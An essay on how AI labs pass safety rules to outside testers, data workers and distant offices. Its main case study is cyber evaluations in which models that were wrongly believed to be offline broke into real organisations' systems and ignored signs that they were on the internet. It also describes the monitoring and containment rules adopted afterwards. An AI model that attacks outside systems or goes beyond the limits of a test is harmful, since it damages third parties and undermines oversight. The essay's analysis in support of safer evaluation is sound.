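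Because incidents are rare, the invented lab could count a more common error instead, such as cyber tests launched with the wrong network profile. It could give its teams a climate questionnaire and a scenario test in January, then count the wrong launches in each team's logs until June. The questionnaire and test need to come first because a team that has already been in trouble will answer differently. If teams that score badly on the scenario test go on to make more mistakes, the lab can use low scores as a warning before the next incident. If neither score predicts wrong launches, the lab should stop collecting both.

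## How do contractors and outside testing firms change the answer?

A lab can count how many tests were launched under the wrong network profile when its own staff run them on its own machines. When another company runs the tests, the lab may not have the logs, and its managers can't sit down with the engineer who chose the settings. They rely on the other company's description of the setup. In 2026, several labs learned that such a description had been wrong.

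### "No internet access"

Irregular, a Tel Aviv startup, tests the hacking skills of new models for the large labs. It has roughly 45 staff, according to Frenkel's *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models*. In a typical test, a model attacks a made-up company on a simulated network and tries to retrieve a hidden piece of information.

During cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic told its models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were connected, and in a few runs the models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner".

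Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. On Thursday 23 July it stopped all its cyber evaluations and began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model could have got online. By Friday it had identified three incidents, involving six runs, the earliest from April. It told Irregular and the affected organisations the following Monday. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

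With only six such runs among 141,006, someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of finding any of them. For a 95% chance, they would have had to read about 55,000. Trying to open a web page from the test machine before the first run would have exposed the fault in seconds. Anthropic lists a check of this kind among the measures that it and Irregular could have taken, along with live monitoring and a closer reading of the transcripts and network logs.

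Anthropic's review covered the runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, but its AI-assisted search missed a set of transcripts from machines that were also connected to the internet. Staff noticed this in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident from January. Anthropic had therefore been wrong for about half a year about how some of its tests were set up. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged, and found nothing else as serious. Irregular had built all four evaluations, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

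### Who assumed what?

Anthropic clearly assumed the machines were offline, since its prompt said so. It is harder to tell what Irregular assumed. Anthropic's July account describes the cause as both a "misunderstanding" and a "misconfiguration", which are different failures. If Irregular meant to close the connection but chose the wrong setting, it understood the rule and made a technical mistake. If it left the connection open on purpose, thinking Anthropic knew, both companies may have done what they intended.

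There is some evidence for each. Anthropic says that neither company knew about the faulty setting until the review, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the access as unintentional. But Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical to a realistic test, since real attackers use the internet. It also plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers "to prevent future misunderstandings", which would do little to prevent a simple mistake. Perhaps some of its tests were supposed to be online and others weren't, and nobody had written down which, but this is a guess because neither company has published the instructions they exchanged.

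The two accounts also differ on what the models were told about their target. Irregular says that in the scenario it examined, the instructions gave the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network. Anthropic says that none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. Both can be true, because instructions can identify a target without ruling out other systems.

Two companies should catch more mistakes than one, but only if both check. Suppose that each, working independently, would miss a wrong setting 10% of the time when it checks. If both always check, they both miss it 1% of the time. If each checks only half the time because it is counting on the other, each misses it 55% of the time, and both miss it about 30% of the time. That is three times the rate for a single company that always checks. These figures are invented, but Anthropic and Irregular each had checks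 available that they didn't carry out thoroughly enough.

Irregular was also working fast. It says pre-release testing usually means running thousands of simulations on several models within 48 to 72 hours. Its engineers normally check that a fictional company's name doesn't belong to a real one. In one scenario they missed a match, which the company describes as a slip ("human oversight").

Security experts weren't impressed by this account. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, points out that Irregular gives three explanations for the matching name: its staff slipped up, the real website was obscure, and new websites can appear after someone has designed a test. Irregular proposes to recheck names continuously, which would mainly help with the last of these. The post omits the number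 of incidents, their dates and who is responsible for the fixes. Irregular may have told its customers more, but an outsider can't judge from the post whether Irregular has understood its mistake.

### One supplier, four labs

Irregular's other customers had the same problem. Meta said Irregular had incorrectly allowed a Meta model to reach the internet during a test, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had been told they were offline when they weren't. Frenkel's article also treats the Hugging Face attack as one of Irregular's tests, but OpenAI says the attack was separate from those tests. Google's case happened in May and affected three companies.

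A supplier that works for several labs can spread a mistake to all of them, but it can also warn them. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Irregular says it had notified every relevant lab by the end of the month, according to Business Today's *Now, Google Gemini becomes latest AI model to break out*. If either company had noticed the January incident at the time, Irregular could have warned its other customers before Google's tests in May.

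It isn't clear how Google found out. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* says that Irregular informed Google at the end of July. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* relays Google's statement that it detected the incidents in July, which could mean that its own staff found them or only that they heard about them then. Google publicly confirmed the incidents after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. It considered earlier disclosure unnecessary because its model had stopped on its own. That reasoning makes sense as a judgment of how the model behaved, but other labs would still have learned something about the supplier from a disclosure.

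The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for several labs, deliberately gave models internet access in an evaluation that summer so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The prompt listed the networks they were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't. But it didn't specify what they were allowed to do on the open internet, and some used real outside accounts and services. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation started, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

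So an outside tester isn't necessarily slow to notice a problem. The institute knew its machines were online and was watching the traffic, whereas Anthropic and Irregular had less reason to watch for traffic they believed was impossible. METR (2026) reports that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### Anthropic's rules for its testers

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules, which it published on 31 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company has asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these rules, and that Anthropic also follows them internally.

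Under the rules, a cyber test runs without internet access by default. Its only outside connection should be to the model, and someone should verify this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds. The tester should first have the model try to escape from the test environment, under close supervision, and should confirm that the task can be solved, because stuck models tend to look for other routes. A monitor given the limits of the exercise should watch each run, end it if the model crosses them, and alert a person.

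The prompt also has to state what is in and out of scope, and the rules cover how to word this. Testers should write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The second wording describes machines that Anthropic didn't run and hadn't checked, and when the description turned out to be false, the models had no instruction to fall back on. An instruction not to access the internet still applies even if somebody has chosen the wrong setting.

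Instructions for people could be written the same way. An engineer whose runbook says that a network is isolated has no reason to test it. If the runbook says, "Keep this test offline, and try to open an outside page before you start", she will find out herself if the network isn't isolated.

The rules would have prevented the incidents if Irregular had followed them. They are less clear about who does what. For example, they say the network check "should be verified" but not by whom. They also don't require the two companies to compare their understanding of a test, though Irregular's planned document on setup and assumptions would help with that. Anthropic could go further and ask for a brief-back between the companies before each new set of tests. An engineer at the testing firm would explain how the machines are connected and why, and someone at the lab who knows what the prompt says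 would listen for differences.

Anthropic says it had no such rules before because its work that spring to harden its own systems missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Its oversight of evaluations had generally been limited to automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. In August, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, isolation, monitoring and stop conditions, and how each side notifies the other when something goes wrong.

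Anthropic has changed its explanation of the incidents and may change it again. In July, it called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of its models. In September, it concluded that the models had also ignored evidence that they were on the real internet, and it regretted inferring the models' beliefs from what they said they believed. It still thinks that none of this would have happened on machines that were properly offline. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls it a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. That seems right for the human side, but it puts rather too little of the blame on the models.

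METR is investigating independently. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that METR's first agreement with Anthropic ran for eight weeks from September and allowed Anthropic employees to share confidential information with METR. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access similar to that of its own risk staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments without approval, apart from limited redactions. An engineer at Anthropic can therefore find out fairly easily what she may tell METR. OpenAI's dismissed researchers say that what they were allowed to share was in dispute.

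METR doesn't seem to have published its findings on the incidents yet. The report it released on 5 November is separate from this investigation and covers how Anthropic uses AI in its research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Until the findings appear, the public account of the misunderstanding comes from the two companies involved.

### Labelling guidelines

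Most data workers can't phone the lab, as Irregular's specialist engineers can. They write prompts for models and rate the answers, usually for a data firm such as Scale AI, Surge AI or GlobalLogic, and a lab's safety directives reach them as labelling guidelines. Labs use the workers' judgements to train and assess models, so if many workers misread the guidelines in the same way, it can affect how a model behaves.

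The public evidence here comes from press reports based on leaked documents and on workers who chose to speak, so it shows what can go wrong better than how often it does. In September 2025 the Guardian described the work of people who rate answers from Google's Gemini for GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary. One of them, Rachael Sawyer, said that the guidelines used to ban racial slurs altogether, but that since February 2025 they had let the model repeat a slur if the user had written it first.

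The change may have had a sensible purpose. The Guardian noted that in December 2024 Google had added an exception to its public policy for cases where the public benefit outweighs the harm, such as education or art, and that a rater might not know this. If a user pastes in an insult containing a slur and asks the model to join in, a rater who has only the guideline could approve a reply that repeats the slur, since the user wrote it first. Knowing about the exception would help the rater see that this reply has nothing to do with education or art.

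TechCrunch reported another change in December 2024. Gemini raters had been allowed to skip questions that needed expertise they lacked, in fields such as coding or mathematics. GlobalLogic then told them, on Google's behalf, to stop skipping these questions, rate the parts they understood and note what they didn't know. Google replied that raters also judge qualities such as style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms. A rater without medical training can judge whether an answer about a drug is well organised, but people who use her rating without reading her note could take a good mark to mean that the dose is right.

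A lab can also overlook data workers when it applies its rules, as Anthropic did with its filters for biological weapons. The guidelines themselves can be wrong, as Meta says its chatbot standards were.

When this kind of training was new, labs published some measurements of how often labellers agreed. In 2022 OpenAI reported that contractors choosing between two answers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. It had screened and trained about 40 contractors and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Anthropic, which had deliberately given its crowdworkers few instructions, reported the same year that its researchers agreed with them about 63% of the time. Guessing would produce 50%, so these figures correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.45 and 0.26. The figures are dated, and the two studies compared different groups of people. Both studies also measured which answer people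 preferred, so a low score could reflect a difference in taste as easily as a misread rule.

### Where the purpose gets lost

A contract with a data firm typically specifies an output, such as 50,000 rated answers by the end of the month with an error rate below 5%. The firm can meet those terms without any of its staff knowing what the ratings are for. Suppose the invented lab wants to stop its model from helping people stalk someone, and orders ratings of answers about finding addresses. The data firm turns this into the rule "Mark the answer unsafe if it contains a home address". Workers who apply the rule perfectly will mark an answer unsafe for giving the address of a museum founder's former home, now open to visitors, and will pass an answer that explains how to follow a colleague home without being seen.

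A quality check wouldn't expose the mistake, because the firm's reviewers compare each rating with the same guideline. They would mark these ratings correct and report a very low error rate to the lab.

Secrecy makes it harder for workers to learn a lab's safety policies on their own. Data firms often give projects code names so that competitors won't learn what a lab is working on. A worker who doesn't know which lab the client is can't look up its published safety framework or use its reporting channel. Despite this secrecy, Business Insider found in June 2025 that Scale AI had kept instructions for clients such as Google, Meta and xAI in online documents that anyone with the link could open.

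As workers leave, a firm loses what they have learned. If 8% leave every month, about 61% of those who attended a briefing in January are still there in July, and about 37% the following January. Newcomers get the guideline, but probably not the discussion that explained it. Layoffs can cause more sudden losses. Wired reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products.

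Payment also affects how carefully people read guidelines. Suppose a worker earns $4 per task and spends 12 minutes on each, or $20 an hour. If she spends another 12 minutes asking about a doubtful case, her rate for that task falls to $10 an hour. If the client changes the guideline and she needs half an hour to read the new version, she loses $10 unless someone pays her for that time. Even a conscientious worker therefore has good reason to skim the new version and guess when she is unsure.

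An hourly wage removes part of this pressure, but a time limit on tasks can bring it back. GlobalLogic's raters were paid by the hour, and some told the Guardian that the time allowed for a task had shrunk from 30 minutes to 15.

All four of these problems have fairly cheap remedies. The lab could add a sentence to each guideline explaining its purpose, tell workers who the client is after they sign a confidentiality agreement, and pay them for time spent reading changes and asking questions. It could also talk to them directly, as OpenAI did in 2022, though a company's lawyers may advise against that.

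### The risk of becoming the employer

Under American labour law, two companies can count as joint employers of the same worker. A staffing firm's client that is a joint employer may have to bargain with the workers' union or share liability for how the firm treats them. The tests for joint employment differ between laws, and regulators have changed them several times in the past decade.

Training another firm's workers in safety rules may make a lab look more like their joint employer. Under a rule that the National Labor Relations Board adopted in 2020, a client's control over another firm's workers can count towards joint employment if the client instructs them how to do their work. Limited, routine instructions about what to do, where and when don't count in the same way. Safety rules very often tell workers how to do something, so a two-hour session on how to recognise a request for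 help with stalking looks more like supervision than a request to rate 500 answers by Friday does.

In 2023 an official of the National Labor Relations Board found that Google was a joint employer of a group of YouTube Music workers in Texas who were employed by the outsourcing firm Cognizant. Google disputed this and refused to bargain with their union, and its contract with Cognizant ended before the courts had settled the matter. When Wired asked about the raters at GlobalLogic, Google said that they worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, and that those companies were responsible for their working conditions.

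One training session probably wouldn't make a lab a joint employer, since that status depends on the whole relationship. But the lawyer who advises on the session has little to gain from allowing it and would share the blame if it caused trouble. A cautious lab might therefore send the data firm its guidelines and leave all the explaining to someone there who has never met the people who wrote them. No lab has said publicly that it holds back training for this reason, and the best evidence that companies do so comes from a much older industry.

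### Contract workers in petrochemical plants

In October 1989 an explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. The petrochemical industry had come to rely heavily on contractors for maintenance and construction, and the US government commissioned a study of whether this made plants more dangerous. James Rebitzer, an economist who worked on the study, analysed its survey data in *Job Safety and Contract Workers in the Petrochemical Industry* (1995).

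Contract workers had more accidents than the plants' own employees. Rebitzer found that safety training and supervision reduced their accidents more when the plant provided them than when the contractor did. Yet many plants left both to the contractor, partly because the law discouraged them from doing otherwise. A plant that trains and directs another firm's workers looks more like their employer and takes on more liability.

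That supports the argument about joint employers quite directly. The study also partly fits the argument about turnover, since contract workers tended to have less experience. It provides no evidence about secrecy, because contract workers at a refinery know whose refinery it is.

There are other reasons for caution. Rebitzer measured accidents, which depend on much more than whether people understand a rule. Plants that chose to train contractors may have been more careful generally, and contractors may have done the more dangerous jobs, although a statistical analysis can adjust for some of this. The work was also physical and on site, so a plant supervisor could walk over to a contractor who was doing something dangerous, whereas a data worker's client may never see her. If anything, that distance gives a lab more reason to make sure the explanation is good.

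In 1992 the US government introduced a safety standard for plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals, which divides safety duties between the plant and its contractors. The plant has to tell the contractor about the known hazards of fire, explosion and toxic release, explain its emergency plan, and periodically evaluate the contractor's performance. The contractor has to train its own workers and keep a training record that includes how it verified that each worker understood the training.

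An AI lab could copy that last requirement. It would give the data firm the purpose of each rule and a scenario test with the authors' answers. The firm would train its workers and run the test, and the lab would see each team's results without supervising anyone. If most workers marked the answer about following a colleague home as acceptable, the lab would know that the guideline needs rewriting. A lawyer would still have to review the arrangement, but checking a supplier's work is a more familiar practice for a client than directing the supplier's staff.

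### What outside firms do better

Doing everything itself would not necessarily make a lab safer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from the company's own research environment. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations, it found various faults in how staff had set up the test environments. Models had used some of these faults, although they didn't compromise any outside systems.

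A specialist firm may also know a hazard better than the lab does. A company that tests models from several developers sees more strange behaviour than any one of those developers. Anthropic says its partners offer an independent view and more diverse tests than it could build alone. An outside firm also has less reason to want a reassuring result because it doesn't own the model, although it does want to keep the lab as a customer.

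Irregular can also change its rules quickly. By 7 August, it had cut off all internet access for the models it tests, according to an unnamed source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). With about 45 staff, it probably didn't need a chain of managers to explain the new rule.

The best argument for an outside firm may be the contract itself. Two teams in the same lab seldom write down what each expects of the other. When a lab hires another company, somebody has to draft an agreement, and that is a chance to settle who checks what. The invented lab's contract could say:

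Before each test, the firm tries to reach an outside address from the test machine and sends the lab the result. The lab doesn't release the model to the firm until a named evaluator has read the result. This is meant to keep a model that can attack computers from reaching real ones.

The first two sentences give each company a duty that the other can check. The third helps in situations the contract doesn't cover, such as when a test machine is offline but shares a disk with one that isn't. The lab remains responsible to the public regardless of the contract, since California's SB 53 puts the duty to follow a safety framework on the developer. The lab would benefit from asking the testing firm's engineers to help draft the clause, because they are likely to know which settings go wrong.

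## What difference do distance and time zones make?

Two offices of the same lab have no contract with each other, so nobody has to write down which office checks what. If the offices are in the same city, staff can clear up a misunderstanding in person. That is much harder when staff in one office finish work just as those in the other arrive.

### How spread out are the labs?

In May, Anthropic (2026) announced an office in Milan, its sixth in Europe after London, Dublin, Paris, Zurich and Munich. In Asia, Anthropic (2025) had recently added offices in Tokyo and Bengaluru and was planning one in Seoul. Many staff in these offices probably sell to businesses and will never run a cyber test. But Anthropic describes the Zurich office as research-focused, and IDA Ireland's *Anthropic announces 200 new jobs in Ireland* (2026) reports that the jobs being added in Dublin include engineering roles.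 CDO Magazine's *Anthropic Expands London Presence with New Office for 800 Employees* (2026) put the company's London staff at more than 200 in April.

OpenAI's headcount has grown even faster than its geographic spread. It had roughly 770 employees at the start of 2024 and more than 1,500 by the end of that year, according to CIO&Leader's *OpenAI plans to scale upto 8,000 employees by 2026*. By March 2026 it had about 4,500, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Fortune (2026). Even if nobody had left, roughly two thirds of its March 2026 employees would have joined within the previous year and a half.

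Both companies have their headquarters in San Francisco, which is nine hours behind Zurich for most of the year. If both offices work from nine to six, Zurich's day ends as San Francisco's begins. An engineer in Zurich who asks headquarters about a rule at ten on Monday morning will see the answer when she arrives on Tuesday, 23 hours later, and if she has a follow-up question, she has to wait until Wednesday. If she has a test due to start on Monday afternoon, she will probably guess what the rule means instead of waiting for the answer.

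### Who has heard what?

People work together more easily when they have what researchers call mutual knowledge, meaning that they know the same things and know that they share them. Someone at headquarters who has just sat through a meeting about the offline rule can assume that the colleague beside her will understand a reference to it. She may also assume, without good reason, that colleagues in Zurich will understand it.

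Cramton (2001), in *The Mutual Knowledge Problem and Its Consequences for Dispersed Collaboration*, followed 13 teams of graduate students for seven weeks as they planned an internet business. Each team had six members, two at each of two American universities and two at a university in Canada, Australia or Portugal. She used their 1,649 e-mails, transcripts of most of their online chats, and essays some of them wrote afterwards to work out what each person knew at each point.

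In 12 of the 13 teams, some members had information that others lacked, and in nine of those teams this caused serious problems. One student, Paul, had a mistake in his mailing list and sent six e-mails to his team without realising that his teammate Don wasn't getting them. A stranger received them instead and never told him. When Don then suggested a different chat room from the one Paul had spent hours choosing, Paul decided that Don resented him for taking the lead. Paul eventually found the mistake, but still described the episode as a power struggle.

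A lab could easily make the same mistake by sending a new rule to a list of "everyone who runs cyber tests" that predates its Zurich office. If staff there then launch a test under the old rule, headquarters may conclude that they are careless, but it would do better to check the mailing list first.

All 13 teams also had trouble interpreting silence. Over the seven weeks, a missing reply meant, among other things, that someone agreed, strongly disagreed, was on holiday, had technical problems or hadn't noticed the question. A leader who sends a directive to five offices and hears nothing from two of them has the same problem. A simple solution is to ask each office to reply with what it will change.

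Teams that communicated more didn't reliably do better. The team with the second-highest average grade exchanged only 65 e-mails. The team that sent the most, 217, took care to keep everyone informed and got on very well, but earned a lower grade. Cramton found no obvious link between the information problems and grades, and the problems did more damage to relationships.

The study had no teams that worked in one place, so it can't show how much of the trouble came from distance. Cramton also judged the seriousness of each problem herself. The students were strangers using the e-mail of the time, whereas engineers at a lab have shared channels and can look up who is in them. I still expect people to make the same basic mistake with better software, because a shared channel shows that a message was available to staff in Zurich, but not whether any of them read it.

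### Fewer people to put you right

Many misunderstandings at work never become incidents because somebody notices them in casual conversation. For example, an engineer might mention at lunch that she is connecting a test to the internet, and a colleague from another team might ask whether she is allowed to.

Holtz (2021) describes how he, Longqi Yang and other researchers studied 61,182 Microsoft employees in the United States between December 2019 and June 2020. The company sent nearly everyone home that spring, but 18% of its staff had worked from home before the pandemic. The researchers assumed that any change in this group's habits came from the pandemic in general, so they subtracted it from the change among newly remote employees to estimate the effect of remote work.

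Remote work made the company more divided. *The Future of Information Work*, a summary by the same research team, reports that the share of collaboration time employees spent with people in other business groups fell by 26%. Employees also had 9% fewer ties that bridged separate working groups, talked live less often, and sent more e-mails and instant messages.

These results fit the worry about passing corrections, but the study measured contact, not understanding. People spent a larger share of their time with close colleagues, who are often better at explaining complicated things, so a team might have understood its own rules as well as before while hearing less about other teams' rules. Full-time work from home during a pandemic also differs from working in a busy office in Zurich. The study also excluded senior leaders and teams that routinely handled particularly sensitive data. At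 an AI lab, those groups would include many of the people who write and carry out safety directives.

*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) comes closer to measuring correction itself. The researchers studied software engineers at a large online retailer, where colleagues must review new code before it goes live. The data cover 1,055 engineers and 174,014 review comments from around the office closures of 2020. Before the closures, some teams sat together and others were split between two buildings about ten minutes' walk apart. Engineers whose team sat together received more comments, but most of that difference disappeared once everybody was at home. The researchers estimate from this change that sitting near teammates increased feedback by 18.3%.

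Engineers disproportionately lost helpful and well-reasoned comments. This matters for safety rules because people learn the reasons behind a practice partly through review. A manager at the retailer said the firm asked senior engineers to explain why they suggested a change. New and young engineers lost the most feedback, and a lab that has tripled in size has many new engineers.

An 18% effect is real but modest. Suppose each comment has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of catching a dangerous network setting. Eight comments would then catch it about 15% of the time, and nine and a half would catch it about 17% of the time. A lab shouldn't rely on comments in either case when software can check the setting.

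The most surprising result is that a ten-minute walk between buildings reduced feedback as much as being several states away. When a team that sat together hired one person elsewhere, feedback also dropped sharply among those who still sat side by side, probably because the whole team moved its meetings online to include the new hire. So a lab with two buildings in San Francisco may already have lost much of the feedback it would lose by opening an office in Zurich. The study didn't measure the effect of the time difference, which comes on top of that.

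Sitting together also has a cost. Experienced engineers wrote less code when they were near their teammates, because they spent more effort helping them.

### Handing over at the end of a shift

A lab with offices in several time zones can have someone awake to watch a long test at any hour, but the offices have to hand the test over to one another. The engineer finishing a shift writes down what the next one has to do but tends to leave out why, because the reason seems obvious after nine hours with the test. After two or three handovers, the engineers on duty may not know the reason.

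Hospitals have the same problem whenever doctors change shifts. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports on nine hospitals in the United States and Canada that taught junior doctors on children's wards to hand over patients in a fixed order, known as I-PASS. The doctor leaving says how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what needs doing, and explains what might go wrong and how to respond. The doctor taking over then repeats the main points in their own words, much like a brief-back.

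The researchers compared six months before the change with the same calendar months after it, covering 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Errors that harmed a patient fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Handovers took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient instead of 2.4.

The study had no control group, so something else could have improved care at the same time. But unpreventable harm hardly changed, as one would expect if better handovers made the difference. The programme also included workshops, role-play, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, and the study can't show which part worked. Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six.

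*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) looked at 705 later handovers in surgery. Handover quality was still much better after 18 months, but there was no significant change in hospital readmissions. A good handover seems to prevent some errors in some places. The doctors in the nine hospitals also handed over in person, which staff in Zurich and San Francisco can't do with each other.

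### One handover, done twice

Suppose the invented lab has offices in both cities. At six on Tuesday evening, an engineer in Zurich hands his cyber tests to a colleague in San Francisco, where it is nine in the morning. He leaves her a note:

"Tests 41 to 60 are running. They have to stay offline. Results are due tomorrow."

At 3 p.m. in San Francisco, the machines in Zurich fail. It is midnight there, so the engineer running the tests can't ask her Zurich colleague anything. Following the runbook, she restarts the tests on her own office's machines with the *isolated* profile. But each office set up its own profiles, and San Francisco's version of *isolated* blocks the internet while leaving the office network open. For the rest of the day, a model that is good at hacking can reach hundreds of company computers, most of which are connected to the internet.

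She writes in the log, "Restarted here on *isolated*, all finished." He reads this on Wednesday and sees nothing wrong, because in Zurich that profile blocks everything. Both believe they have followed the directive, and a reviewer who searched the logs for the right profile name would agree.

Now suppose he writes a longer note:

"Tests 41 to 60 are running, and 12 have finished. The model may be able to break into real computers, so it mustn't be able to reach any, including ours. You can restart a test or install packages from the mirror, but don't change the network settings. If you aren't sure about something, stop the run, because late results are fine. If the model scans anything outside the test network, stop it and page security."

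This gives her the purpose and the limits, and it settles in advance what to do about the deadline. However, it allows her to restart a test without specifying where.

Before he goes home, he calls her and asks what she would do if the machines in Zurich failed. She says she would restart the tests in San Francisco under the *isolated* profile. Since the note mentions the company's own computers, he asks whether her version blocks those too. She checks and finds that it doesn't. They agree that she will leave the tests stopped if Zurich fails, and she asks the infrastructure team to fix the profile.

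In a five-minute call, they discover something that neither of them knew to write down. They can have this call only because one working day ends as the other begins. When San Francisco hands over at six in the evening, it is three in the morning in Zurich. For that handover, the two engineers could talk nine hours earlier, before the San Francisco shift starts, and discuss what might go wrong overnight. If they can't, the engineer in Zurich could write out his plan when he arrives and wait for someone on call in San Francisco to confirm it before he changes anything.

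### The case for being far apart

People who work in different places have to write things down, which has advantages. Someone who joins later can find the rules, every office gets the same wording, and an auditor can see who asked what and when. Because the team had worked by e-mail, Cramton could establish that Don never received Paul's messages. If Paul had forgotten to tell Don something in person, she would have had only their memories to go on.

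Writing also gives people time to think. Cramton cites experiments in which groups that used live text chat shared less information than groups that met in person. In a follow-up that gave scattered groups three weeks and let them reply whenever they liked, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

Teams can also learn to work around a lack of shared knowledge. *Navigating the mutual knowledge problem* (Koppman and Gupta, 2014) compares two matched product development teams over ten months and describes how people who worked apart developed their own ways of doing this. Because the study covers only two teams, it shows that this is possible but not how often it happens.

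However, distance doesn't always increase the amount of useful writing. Staff at Microsoft sent more messages when they worked from home, but engineers at the retailer received fewer written comments on their code when they sat apart. Emanuel and her colleagues think that talking in person encourages people to write to each other too. A lab with distant offices might therefore have thousands of messages about the offline rule but none that explains it. For the lab to benefit from writing, somebody has to keep the current rule, its purpose and the answers to past questions in one place that every office uses.

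None of this research took place inside an AI lab, so it doesn't show how much worse a safety directive gets across in Zurich than in San Francisco. The invented lab could make a rough estimate by recording each person's office when it runs its scenario test. It could also ask each office to look up what its own *isolated* profile blocks.
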